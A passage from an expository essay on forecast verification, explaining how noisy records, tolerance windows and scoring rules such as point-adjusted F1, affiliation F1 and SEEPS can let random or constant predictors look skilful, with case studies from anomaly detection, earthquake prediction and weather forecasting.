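Under the logarithmic score, a 1% share of bad records is enough to put the worse forecast ahead, because the penalty for a normally distributed forecast grows with the square of the distance between the recorded value and the forecast mean. Under the other score, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to that distance, so the typing errors add similar amounts to the two forecasters' penalties. But a slightly widened forecast would score better than the correct one under this score too.

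### What noise costs when the ranking survives

Even when noise doesn't change the expected ranking, it makes a real difference between forecasters harder to detect. The informed and constant forecasters from the previous section have squared errors of 0.4 and 1 against the true value. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance, called the *power* of the test, of finding this difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This takes about 37 independent cases with perfect observations, about 63 with an error variance of 0.5, and about 141 with an error variance of 2. The expected difference in squared error is 0.6 throughout, but noise makes the differences in individual cases more variable.

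Patton compared two forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares over 2,500 trading days between 1993 and 2003. One was the average squared return over the past 60 days, and the other, RiskMetrics, gave more weight to recent days. RiskMetrics did better under the QLIKE loss function. Its lead was significant at the 5% level with all three volatility proxies based on returns within the day, but was just short of significance with the squared daily return.

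Official statistics have the same problem because agencies keep revising them. In one extreme case, the first three published estimates of US GDP for the first quarter of 2008 showed growth, while the figures available in September 2020 showed a decline of almost 2.5%.

Hoga and Dimitriadis used such revisions to test their theory on US growth forecasts for 1985 to 2019, taken from a survey of professional forecasters and from Federal Reserve staff. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be more accurate than those made two or four quarters ahead, so the researchers ran 12 tests for this difference with each of four versions of the GDP figures. The latest figures gave stronger evidence of it than the first estimates in all 12 tests, and the strongest evidence of the four versions in nine.

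The tests share the same quarters and much of the same data, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent successes would be. None reached the 5% level, even with the latest figures. Nearly 35 years of data were not enough to firmly establish that later forecasts of growth are better than earlier ones, so economists are unlikely to be able to tell which of two similar forecasters is better. More accurate records would help, but quarterly data would still be scarce.

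### The choice of reference dataset

Evaluators sometimes have several records to choose from. Seasonal forecasters, who predict average conditions months ahead, often use a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a model. Ramon and colleagues point out that reanalysis errors are not negligible for quantities such as wind speed and rainfall. They warn against choosing a reference dataset arbitrarily, whether it is a reanalysis or measurements at individual points. They also show that evaluators can approximate the true skill with any of these datasets if they account for its uncertainty, for example by using a reanalysis that consists of several equally plausible reconstructions.

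Seasonal forecasters often measure skill by correlating forecasts with an observational dataset. If the forecast and dataset errors are independent, the measured correlation is the forecast's correlation with the truth multiplied by the dataset's correlation with the truth. Suppose a wind forecast has a true correlation of 0.50. It scores 0.45 against a dataset that has a correlation of 0.9 with the true wind, and 0.35 against one that has a correlation of 0.7. A weaker forecast with a true correlation of 0.45 would score 0.41 against the better dataset, and would appear more skillful than the first forecast if that one were scored against the worse dataset. Using the same dataset for both forecasts prevents this reversal, unless one of the forecasts shares errors with the dataset.

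### Questions that a named source settles

Forecasting contests often name the source that will settle a question, which makes the recorded value the target. Suppose someone in early 2008 thought there was an 80% chance that the US economy was shrinking, but only a 30% chance that the first official estimate would show it. If the question is about the first estimate, the right answer is 30%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for answering 80%. A forecaster who answers 80% and later complains that the government got the figure wrong was predicting the state of the economy instead of the estimate.

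Naming the source and the date in advance lets forecasters study how the source tends to err and prevents anyone from changing the outcome to favour a particular forecast. The influenza contest did this by scoring against the figures published in week 28. A later date usually gives better data but delays the scores.

The disadvantage is that the recorded value may no longer reflect what people wanted to know. The essay *Systematizing Epistemics* gives the example of a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020, which could turn into a question about how fast laboratories developed and deployed tests. If a source shuts down, leaves an old number on its website and refers readers to a replacement, a strict rule still settles the question with the old number.

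The essay compares two ways of handling this by analogy with accounting. American accountants work mainly from detailed rules, while international standards rely more on general principles. A question that names "the number published by source X" follows the rule-based approach. One that asks for "the best published estimate" leaves more to judgement, but it can still be resolved if the source disappears or a better one appears. Rules make sense when people don't trust the judge or need to know in advance exactly how the question will resolve. The author would still choose the judge beforehand, and would let the intention behind a question decide only when its wording is ambiguous.

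A reader objected that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than an occasional resolution that misses the question's intention. The reader had lost confidence in the prediction market Polymarket after concluding that it had changed the criteria for a question on the US election. The reader also noted that people disagree about which questions are ambiguous. This is a serious difficulty for the author's compromise, because someone has to decide whether the wording is clear before deciding whether the intention counts.

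When a judge decides the outcome, forecasts are still scored against a recorded value, which is now the judge's decision instead of a published figure. That decision can also be wrong, and forecasters have to predict it. Wrong decisions hurt confident forecasters most. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to outcomes that happen 99% of the time, a more cautious forecaster gives them 90%, and the judge resolves 5% of questions the wrong way at random. Those outcomes are then recorded as happening about 94% of the time, so the cautious forecaster gets the better expected Brier score even though the first forecaster's probabilities were correct.

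| Forecast | Logarithmic score, correct outcomes | Logarithmic score, judge's outcomes | Brier score, correct outcomes | Brier score, judge's outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.281 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| 90% | 0.127 | 0.235 | 0.018 | 0.057 |

The cautious forecaster overtakes the better one under both scores, though only barely under the Brier score. A published source that is wrong just as often would have the same effect, so the choice of source matters only if one makes fewer mistakes or forecasters can anticipate its mistakes more easily.

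For scoring forecasters, a fixed source and date seem the better default, with a judge named in advance in case the source fails. Relying on a judge's decision is more attractive for long-range questions, where sources are likely to change and readers care about the event itself. But a judge trying to establish the true value also has to decide when to stop waiting for better evidence. For example, a question about whether the economy actually shrank in early 2008 would probably have resolved the wrong way at first, and correcting it later would have meant rescoring everyone who answered. A question about the first estimate of GDP for that period would have resolved within months and needed no correction.

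## Whether random and constant predictors profit in practice

It is easy to construct an example in which tolerance makes an ignorant forecaster look good. In the past few years, several groups have also tested this by scoring random forecasts, though a defender of tolerance can reasonably object that nobody enters such forecasts in a serious evaluation. Most of these tests come from anomaly detection, where a very generous form of tolerance was standard for years.

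### Credit for a whole segment

Anomaly detectors monitor a stream of measurements, such as the temperature of a machine, and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Evaluators compare the alarms with labels that people have added to the data, usually marking each anomaly as a segment of consecutive time steps. These labels serve as the recorded values, and they contain errors. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, point out that the start and end of an anomaly can be ambiguous and that annotators disagree about them.

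The usual score is F1. It combines *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are anomalous, with *recall*, the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Xu and colleagues introduced *point adjustment* in 2018 for monitoring web services. It gives a detector that flags any step of an anomalous segment credit for flagging the whole segment. The rationale, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, is that a single alarm during an anomaly might be enough for someone to react in time. In that study's illustration, point adjustment raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85, out of a maximum of 1.

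Random alarms gain even more from point adjustment. Suppose each anomaly lasts 100 steps, anomalies cover 10% of the series, and a program flags 5% of all steps at random. Its precision is 10% and its recall is 5%, so F1 is 0.07. With point adjustment, the program misses an anomaly only if it flags none of the 100 steps, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so recall rises to 99.4%. Correct alarms then make up 9.94% of all steps and false alarms 4.5%, so precision is 9.94/14.44, or 69%, and F1 is 0.81.

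One lucky alarm earns credit for 100 steps, while a false alarm counts as only one wrong step. Longer anomalies increase the imbalance. If they last 1,000 steps, a program that flags 0.5% of steps at random scores 0.97.

A constant predictor gains nothing from point adjustment. Flagging every step gives a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%, so F1 is 0.18 with or without the adjustment. Never flagging any step gives an F1 of 0.

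Now compare the random program with a detector that has real skill. It finds half of the anomalies, flags the first 60 steps of each, and never raises a false alarm. The table includes some stricter alternatives to point adjustment:

| Scoring method | Random alarms at 5% of steps | Random alarms at the best rate | Real detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step separately | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
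| Point adjustment | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Point adjustment only if the detector flags at least 20% of the segment | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Point adjustment only if the detector flags one of the first 10 steps | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Recall by segment, precision by step | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Only full point adjustment puts the random program ahead. The last method, the composite F-score, still counts an anomaly as detected after one alarm, but it doesn't count that alarm as 100 correct ones when it computes precision. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, recommend it when a single warning during an anomaly is enough.

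The reversal also happened on real benchmarks. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, found that random anomaly scores could rival the best published methods after point adjustment, which most studies used at the time. The published detectors may still have had skill, but their high scores were no evidence of it, because a detector without skill could get them too. Kim and colleagues proposed the rule that a detector must flag a minimum share of the segment.

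### Testing the replacements

Researchers have since developed many other scores. Yang and colleagues compared more than 20 old and new scores using real detectors and random predictors. They found that the scores differed by up to a factor of ten in how well they separated the two, with point adjustment among the weakest.

Much of the evidence for the newer scores came from their inventors. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) independently tested eleven of these scores, with point adjustment as a control. The main dataset was the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each, typically covering 0.34% of the series. Lyu also checked the results on five other benchmarks (SMD, SMAP, MSL, NAB and PSM), although PSM contributed only one series.

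For each series, Lyu made 41 attempts that used no information about where the anomaly was: ten each of random noise, a random walk, a single spike and a regular train of spikes, plus one constant alarm. An attempt succeeded if it reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. Lyu called a score "gameable" if this happened on at least a quarter of the series.

A single random run rarely succeeded, but the best of many runs did much better on some scores:

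| Score | One run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point adjustment only if the detector flags at least half of the segment | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1, which compares whole segments | 1% | 3% | 6% |

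With one run, ordinary point adjustment was already gameable, but none of its replacements were gameable on any of the benchmarks, so the new scores are an improvement. However, affiliation F1 became gameable with the best of three runs, and with the best of 41 it did worse than point adjustment, which was gamed successfully about 76% of the time.

Affiliation F1 shows most directly how tolerance causes this. In Lyu's tests, a detector whose alarms were off by four times the length of a typical anomaly still scored about as well as the best real detector. A single random run typically scored 0.68, so a run only slightly better than that would score close to the top.

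Random scores have an average area under the ROC curve of 0.5, but the area varies widely when a series has only one anomaly, because a random walk may happen to be high throughout it. The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall for every alarm threshold. When only 0.34% of steps are anomalous, random alarms have very low precision. The area under this curve was typically 0.006 for one random run and 0.51 for the best real detector, a difference too large for a random predictor to overcome by luck.

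If a random run had the same 2% chance of success on every series, the best of 41 runs would succeed on 56% of them. With the precision–recall area, the best run succeeded on only 8%, so the successes were concentrated in a few series. Lyu found that the real detectors also scored poorly on those series. On the series where affiliation F1 and the ROC scores failed, the real detectors typically scored 0.97 to 1.00, so weak detectors don't explain those failures.

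But the figures for 41 runs overstate what most researchers could gain from a lucky run, because Lyu picked the best run separately for each series. If random scores average 0.5 on each series with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 41 runs on one series would score about 0.93. Researchers usually report an average over a benchmark, however. If they had to use the same run for all 250 series, most of the luck would cancel out, and the best of 41 averages would be about 0.53. The larger number matters when someone reports results for individual series or picks a different run for each.

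The constant alarm did well on one score, a version of the precision–recall area with a tolerance zone around the anomaly. No-skill attempts succeeded on 52% of series, and the constant alarm was the most effective of them. Lyu attributes this to a weak comparison, since the best real detector typically scored only 0.19 on those series. That explanation is fair, but an evaluator using this score still could not have told a useful detector from a constant alarm.

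The other benchmarks mostly confirmed the pattern, with two exceptions. On SMD, where the real detectors were strongest, even the best of 41 random runs rarely came close to them. On NAB, 41 random runs were enough to game several scores that had been hard to game on other datasets.

### Stress recorded at the press of a button

A tolerance window in time is easier to justify when the labels are single moments. *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (Skat-Rørdam, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets from people who wore a wrist sensor in daily life and pressed a button when they felt stressed. The ADARP dataset covers adults with alcohol use disorder, and Wrist Angel covers young people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Stress lasts much longer than a button press, so an alarm a minute early may well be right.

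In their *window-based F1*, an alarm counts as correct if a labelled event falls within a window around it, and an event counts as detected if an alarm falls within a window around the event. They used it to score TimesFM, a general forecasting model that its developers had trained on over 100 billion data points. They also scored random predictions, and added a third dataset, ROAD, in which an observer continuously rated the stress of drivers. The model's scores were:

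| Window | ADARP | Wrist Angel | ROAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary F1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 30 seconds | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 minutes | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 20 minutes | 0.80 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

On ROAD, the labels marked 57% of the test data as stressful, and random predictions scored above 0.7 with every window. The model scored 0.11 to 0.17 higher than random predictions with the 30-second window and 0.02 to 0.05 higher with the 5-minute window. Both had perfect scores with the 20-minute window. On Wrist Angel, random predictions scored 0 with the two shortest windows, 0.04 with 5 minutes and 0.10 with 20 minutes. Their scores also stayed low on ADARP.

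The researchers didn't test a constant alarm, because their second baseline scored 0 by definition. On ROAD, a constant alarm would have a precision of 57% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of 0.73 without a tolerance window. Random predictions scored only about 0.5 without one, so the constant alarm is the harder baseline to beat in dense data.

On ADARP, a constant alarm would score at most 0.15, far below the model's 0.80. The test data contain 319 labelled moments in about 1,330 hours, so 20-minute windows around them cover at most 8% of the time. Here, scoring with the window showed a connection between alarms and events that did not appear at all in ordinary F1.

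However, that connection may not reflect skill at predicting stress. The researchers gave the model the labels from the previous eight and a half minutes, and acknowledge that this can artificially raise its predictions around labelled events. A rule that sounds an alarm one minute after every button press would score a perfect 1 with the 20-minute window, although it predicts nothing. The timing of the model's alarms is consistent with the model reacting to button presses too. It forecasts about a minute ahead, so an alarm that reacts to a press can come at most about 9.6 minutes later, and on ADARP every alarm was within ten minutes of a press. A rule that repeats recent labels would be a fairer reference than random predictions, because it would help show whether the model does more than repeat those labels.

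### The solar-wind detector

In *PISCES*, Lee and March (2026) changed the window but kept the same alarms. PISCES is a neural network that flags unusual solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, before it reaches Earth. Lee and March compared its alarms with catalogues of shocks, high-speed streams and coronal mass ejections. The times in these catalogues are uncertain by one to two hours, so the main results use a window of three hours either way.

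They also tried windows from half an hour to six hours for one version of the model. The false alarm ratio is the share of flagged periods that match no catalogued event. The two columns for random alarms are calculations from their figures:

| Window | Events detected, of 848 | False alarm ratio | Events detected by random alarms (estimate) | False alarm ratio of random alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
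| ±0.5 hours | 61 | 0.557 | 34 | 0.943 |
| ±1 hour | 82 | 0.521 | 41 | 0.930 |
| ±2 hours | 130 | 0.422 | 57 | 0.905 |
| ±3 hours | 155 | 0.352 | 71 | 0.881 |
| ±6 hours | 201 | 0.188 | 114 | 0.817 |

The widest window more than triples the number of detected events and cuts the false alarm ratio by two thirds, without adding any alarms. The false alarm ratio of random alarms is the share of time outside the windows. The estimate of how many events they detect is rougher and assumes 469 alarms of about 65 minutes each, because the model's alarms covered about 1% of the time and three runs of a closely related version averaged 469 alarms.

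By this estimate, the model's lead over random alarms grows from about 27 events with the narrowest window to 84 with the three-hour window. Widening the window to six hours adds 46 detected events, but random alarms would gain about 43. Widening it to three hours therefore seems to capture real detections that a stricter window would miss, while the next three hours add almost only chance matches. This supports the researchers' choice of window, which they based on the errors in the catalogues.

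The competing methods were scored only with the three-hour window, so the results don't show whether they would gain as much from a wider one. With that window, a simple measure of how far the readings are from their long-run averages had an average precision of 0.341, compared with 0.322 for the version of PISCES in the table. Average precision summarises the precision–recall curve, and for random scores it equals the share of time inside the windows. Between the narrowest and widest windows, it rises from 0.220 to 0.419 for PISCES and from 0.057 to 0.183 for random scores. PISCES's score nearly doubles, but it falls from 3.9 to 2.3 times the random score.

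### Earthquake predictions in Greece

A prediction can be slightly wrong about time, place and magnitude at once, and the allowances for the three errors multiply. This was central to a dispute in the 1990s over the VAN group, which said it could predict earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground. The group was named after the Greek scientists Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos.

Suppose a random prediction has a 1% chance of matching an earthquake within the allowed errors. Doubling the allowed distance quadruples the area, and doubling the allowed time doubles the expected number of earthquakes. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so accepting events 0.7 units smaller multiplies the number by about five. Together, these changes raise the expected number of matching earthquakes fortyfold, from 0.01 to 0.4, and the chance of at least one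 match from 1% to 33%.

If 10 of 20 predictions then succeed, the success rate is 50%, but chance alone would produce 6.6 successes on average. In *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*, a comment dating from a 1996 journal debate about VAN, Riedel (2018) recommends reporting the ratio of actual successes to those expected by chance, which is about 1.5 here. Under Riedel's significance test, which also works when some predictions are easier than others, random predictions have about an 8% chance of doing at least this well.

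In 1992, Francesco Mulargia and Paolo Gasperini tested the VAN earthquake predictions, assuming that earthquakes strike independently and uniformly over time. In many of their tests, VAN did much worse than random predictions would. The VAN group replied that the tests included aftershocks, which it did not try to predict. Riedel thought this probably explained the result and called for a new test without aftershocks, but criticised the group for not giving a rule for excluding them. Without such a rule, defenders can decide after an earthquake whether it counts as a miss.

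Place caused a similar problem. Mulargia and Gasperini tested only the timing of the predictions, so their tests could not detect any skill at predicting locations. An analysis by Takayama in 1993 did include location. But earthquakes in Greece cluster in certain areas, and a forecaster who always names those areas will have many successes without knowing anything about the next earthquake. (Hamill and Juras's two-island example has the same flaw.)

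Earthquakes also cluster in time, which makes random predictions too weak a reference. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, showed this with a mechanical rule. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicts another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days. It predicted about 5% of the earthquakes in a global catalogue for 2000 to 2004. Luen and Stark then kept the predictions fixed and shuffled the earthquake times, as many published tests do. The rule did better on the real catalogue than on over 99.9% of the shuffled ones.

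By the usual standard, this success is highly significant, even though the rule uses no electrical signals and no theory of earthquakes. Luen and Stark therefore recommend comparing predictions with such a simple rule, using the earthquakes that actually happened and the same allowed errors. Yan Kagan and Stark had each used such rules to assess the VAN predictions. The comparison also has to account for how much space and time the alarms cover, because an alarm covering all of Greece at all times would never miss an earthquake there.

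VAN's supporters were not persuaded. A 2013 book described the method's "success" over thirty years, and *Geoelectric field and seismicity changes preceding the 2018 Mw6.8 earthquake* (2019) still analysed electrical signals in Greece. The statistical debate doesn't rule out that the signals contain some information. Riedel proposed testing separately whether they tend to come before earthquakes, even if VAN's predictions of the time were poor. A high success rate obtained with generous allowances would not answer that question.

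### Experts who were almost right

Political forecasters can less often blame a wrong forecast on measurement error, so they argue about how close the event came to happening. This argument is sometimes reasonable. In 1995, Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, so someone who had predicted independence was nearly right.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts by 284 experts. Those who relied on one big idea, whom he called "hedgehogs", did worse than the more eclectic "foxes". When their predictions failed, experts often said that they had been almost right, that only the timing was off, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for these defences. In one set of adjustments, he moved the recorded outcome part of the way towards what the expert had predicted. The adjustments narrowed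 the gap between the two groups, but the foxes generally stayed ahead.

Tetlock also found that experts used these defences much more after failures than after successes. Few people whose predictions come true volunteer that they were almost wrong. This asymmetry matters more than the size of the adjustment. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the evaluator counts a near miss as 0.3 instead of 0. If every failure qualifies, the expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

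| Forecast | No adjustment | Failures count as 0.3 | Failures count as 0.3 and successes as 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.04 |
| 65% | 0.27 | 0.123 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.185 | 0.20 |

With the one-sided adjustment, a forecast of 65% scores best, so forecasters gain by exaggerating the chance of dramatic events. If only the bold forecaster asks for the adjustment, a forecast of 90% scores 0.185, which beats the honest forecaster's unadjusted 0.25. Treating near successes the same way as near failures makes the honest forecast score best again in this example.

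The defenders' best argument is that strict yes-or-no scoring marks down some good judgement, because history could easily have gone differently. But such scoring also credits forecasts that came true by luck, and over many questions the two kinds of luck should roughly balance. The hedgehogs could still have been unlucky as a group, but the rescoring makes it less likely that bad luck explains their whole deficit.

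### When a window reveals skill

Real evaluations do inflate the scores of no-skill predictors, but some kinds of tolerance inflate them more than others. Random predictors benefit most when a lucky hit adds much more to the score than a false alarm subtracts, or when only the best of many attempts is reported. Constant predictors benefit when the accepted outcomes cover much of the record, as on ROAD or in the table of normal forecasts with very wide windows. Neither condition holds for the button presses in ADARP, where at least 92% of the time still falls outside the 20-minute windows.

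Tolerance is most likely to reveal real skill when its width matches a known error in the record. A true detection that misses the catalogued time by an hour then counts, while a random alarm is only slightly more likely to score a hit. Widening the window beyond the known error recovers few true detections, and the added hits come mostly from chance. The solar-wind figures suggest that this began at about three hours. To find the corresponding width for other data, evaluators have to widen the window for a good reference forecast as well as for the random and constant predictors.

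## Verification rules that prevent the inflation

Evaluators can adopt six rules to keep tolerance from inflating scores:

- Rank forecasters by a proper score, and report tolerance-based figures only as a supplement.
- Score the reference forecast with the same window, and use the best constant forecast for that window.
- Fix the window beforehand, from independent evidence of measurement error or user need.
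- Report the score for a range of windows.
- Charge for the share of time or space that alarms cover, and let each alarm match only one event.
- Disclose the number of attempts.

The dispute is over which of them are enough. Each stops some exploits and leaves others open.

### Ranking by a proper score

A strictly proper score does not reward the overly sharp forecasts that the influenza contest rewarded, or the overly wide ones that score best when evaluators blur the observation. It also has no tolerance window, so nobody can tune a constant forecast to the window or pick a flattering width afterwards. Evaluators can still publish hit rates alongside the score, as Bracher proposed for influenza.

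Propriety does not apply directly to forecasts of a single number or category, because these can't express a forecaster's whole belief. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) describes a weaker property, *consistency*, which Murphy and Daan defined in 1985. A *directive* tells forecasters how to turn a belief into a forecast, such as "report the mean" or "forecast rain if its chance is above 50%". A score is consistent with a directive if following the directive gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent with reporting the mean, while a hit count is not.

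Using a proper score doesn't guarantee that the reference forecast is fair. The Brier score is proper, but the Brier skill score was one of the three measures that showed skill for random forecasts in Hamill and Juras's two-island example.

### When only the winner counts

The definition of a proper score assumes that forecasters want the best *expected* score. In many contests only the top scorer wins anything, so forecasters care about their chance of finishing first instead. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this difference can matter even when there are many questions and the organisers use the Brier score, contrary to a common belief.

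Suppose a contest has 20 independent yes-or-no questions. One forecaster knows which answer is likelier on each question and that its chance is 70%. The only rival knows nothing and always says 50%. If k questions turn out the less likely way, an honest forecaster's total penalty is 0.09(20 − k) + 0.49k, against 5 for the rival. The honest forecaster therefore wins if k is below 8. Counting a tie as half a win, the results are:

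| Probability reported for the likelier answer | Expected Brier score per question | Wins if k is below | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (honest) | 0.210 | 8 | 83% |
| 60% | 0.220 | 9 | 92% |
| 51% | 0.246 | 10 | 95% |

Moving towards the rival's forecast makes the expected score worse but less variable, which helps a forecaster who is ahead. Monroe and colleagues proved that with enough questions, if everyone else reports roughly honestly, the well-informed forecaster does better by moving halfway to 50% than by reporting honestly. Although honest reporting never becomes the better strategy, the gain from moving becomes tiny in a long contest in this example, because with 200 questions the well-informed forecaster would win more than 99% of the time by reporting honestly.

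Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive, because bold forecasts make their scores more variable. With a single question, both forecasters in the example should claim certainty. The informed one names the more likely answer, the uninformed one picks an answer at random, and the informed one wins 60% of the time.

Monroe and colleagues also proved that two competing forecasters will report approximately what they believe if both have a real chance of winning and are uncertain enough about the outcomes and each other's forecasts. They expect this to apply to contests without too many questions, such as geopolitical tournaments. Researchers have designed other ways to choose a winner, including lotteries, but few organisers use them. A simpler solution, if the budget allows, is to pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score.

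### A reference that faces the same test

If evaluators use the same window for the forecast and the reference, a constant forecast can't appear skilful just because it was given a looser window. Using the best constant for that window as the reference also prevents another constant from beating it, as "1 mm every day" beat the mean in the rainfall example. Jolliffe and Stephenson recommend more broadly that a forecast should have to beat the best score any unskilled forecast could get. To apply this rule, evaluators have to work out which forecast would score best for someone with no information.

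A constant is too weak a reference if the usual conditions vary within the data. *Verification of cloud-fraction forecasts* (Hogan, O'Connor and Illingworth, 2009) compared weather models with radar and lidar measurements of cloud at different heights. Cloud is more common at some heights than others, so random forecasts with the right frequency at each height had a skill of 0.028. Using those random forecasts as the reference lowered one model's skill from 0.531 to 0.518. This correction was small, but it can be much larger where climates differ more, as on the two islands.

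This rule also does nothing about the width of the window, so evaluators can still raise a weak forecaster's skill score by widening it.

### Equitability, or making all constant forecasts tie

Evaluators can use a score that gives every constant forecast the same result, so they don't have to look for the best one. Gandin and Murphy named such scores *equitable* in 1992. They required all constant and random forecasts to have the same expected score, usually zero. They also required the score to be a weighted sum of the numbers of correct and incorrect forecasts of each kind, with weights that may depend on how common the event is.

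With two categories, only one score meets both requirements, apart from changes of scale. If frost occurs on 10% of days, it gives 9 points for a correct forecast of frost, 1/9 of a point for a correct forecast of no frost, and −1 for any mistake. In general, a correct forecast of a category earns the odds against that category. Over 100 days with 10 frosts, this gives:

| Forecaster | Frosts forecast | False alarms | Percent correct | Average equitable score |
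| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no frost" | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0 |
| Always "frost" | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% | 0 |
| "Frost" at random on half the days | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 0 |
| Skilled forecaster | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 87% | 0.50 |

The skilled forecaster gets 6 × 9 + 81 × 1/9 − 13 = 50 points in 100 days. Percent correct ranks this forecaster below one who says "no frost" every day, but the equitable score does not. The average daily score of 0.5 equals the share of frosts that the forecaster predicted (0.6) minus the share of frost-free days with a false alarm (0.1). This difference is the *Peirce skill score*, which dates from 1884. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.52 on it, even though forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct more often.

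Hogan and colleagues explain why all random forecasters should have the same expected score. If one can expect a better score than another, a forecaster with real skill may score between them and rank below someone who is guessing. The hit rate for events is an extreme case. One of the weather models in the cloud study correctly forecast 62% of the cloud, while a forecast of cloud everywhere would have scored 100%.

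Some scores are equitable only in large samples. The equitable threat score gives random forecasts a positive expected score, which falls below 0.01 only with more than about 30 forecasts. The problem is much worse for the odds ratio skill score. With 1,000 forecasts of an event that happens 2% of the time, random forecasts can have an expected score of about −0.5 instead of zero. The fractions skill score for rain maps is not equitable at all, because a score of zero represents the worst possible forecast rather than a random one.

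### What equitable scores reward

Equitability constrains how constant and random forecasts score but doesn't determine what a forecaster with information should report. Suppose the forecaster in the frost example believes the chance of frost is r. Forecasting frost has an expected score of 9r − (1 − r), and forecasting no frost has an expected score of (1 − r)/9 − r. Frost is the better forecast whenever r is above 10%, the long-run frequency. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% should therefore forecast frost here, but no frost in a place where half the days have frost.

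Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show that most equitable scores in the meteorological literature work in a similar way. Under these scores, the optimal report is a *crossing point*, where the forecaster's probability of a value at or below that point rises from below the climatological probability to above it.

In one of their examples, daily maximum temperatures have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C, and a forecaster expects 28 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If both distributions are normal, their cumulative distributions cross at 33.3 °C, which is 1.33 standard deviations above each mean. This is the best temperature to report, although it is more than 5 °C above what the forecaster expects and the forecaster sees only a 9% chance of a hotter day.

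The best-known score of this kind is SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), which Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues introduced in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (2010). Researchers now use it widely to compare rain forecasts from physics-based and machine-learned models. SEEPS sorts days into dry (at most 0.2 mm), light rain and heavy rain. At each location, it sets the boundary between light and heavy rain so that light days are twice as common as heavy ones. Its penalties depend on how common each category is.

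Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a dry day, 50% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. The expected penalties, with the lowest in bold, are:

| Share of days that are dry | Forecast "dry" | Forecast "light" | Forecast "heavy" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (wet climate) | **0.64** | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.94 |
| 80% (dry climate) | 2.25 | 1.00 | **0.73** |

With the same beliefs, the forecaster should predict heavy rain in the dry climate, although it has only a 10% chance, and no rain in the wet climate. These beliefs are about categories whose boundary moves with the climate, so Taggart and Loveday also tested a fixed distribution of rainfall in millimetres. They imagined one weather system crossing nine places, with a 65% chance of rain and a mean of 2.9 mm at each. SEEPS favoured forecasts above roughly 6 mm where rain falls on at most 40% of days, and below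 0.2 mm where it falls on at least 70%.

A model could therefore improve its SEEPS score by producing too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones, without predicting the weather any better. These are thought experiments, so they don't show that SEEPS has ranked any real models wrongly. But tuning a model to SEEPS is likely to push it toward these biases.

Taggart and Loveday, like Gneiting, recommend deciding what a single-number forecast should represent before choosing a score. They discuss the mean as an example. Mean rainfall can be added up over hours or across a river catchment, and it does not depend on the local climate. However, scores that reward accurate means may favour smooth maps and so give machine-learned models an advantage.

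### Two meanings of hedging

Some meteorologists describe SEEPS as resistant to hedging. Taggart and Loveday trace the disagreement over this claim to two meanings of "hedging". In the older sense, forecasters hedge before the outcome, by reporting something other than what they believe. In the other sense, which Rodwell and colleagues took from Stephenson (2000), *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, hedging means relabelling forecasts once the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is known, to see whether the score improves.

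In the frost table, the skilled forecaster predicted frost on 15 days, and frost occurred on 6 of them (40%). Relabelling all 15 forecasts as "no frost" would raise percent correct from 87% to 90% but lower the equitable score from 0.50 to 0. Relabelling a random selection of them would also lower the equitable score, because 40% is above frost's long-run frequency of 10%. Similarly, moving some forecasts to a neighbouring category improves the SEEPS score only if the original category occurred less often after those forecasts than it does in general.

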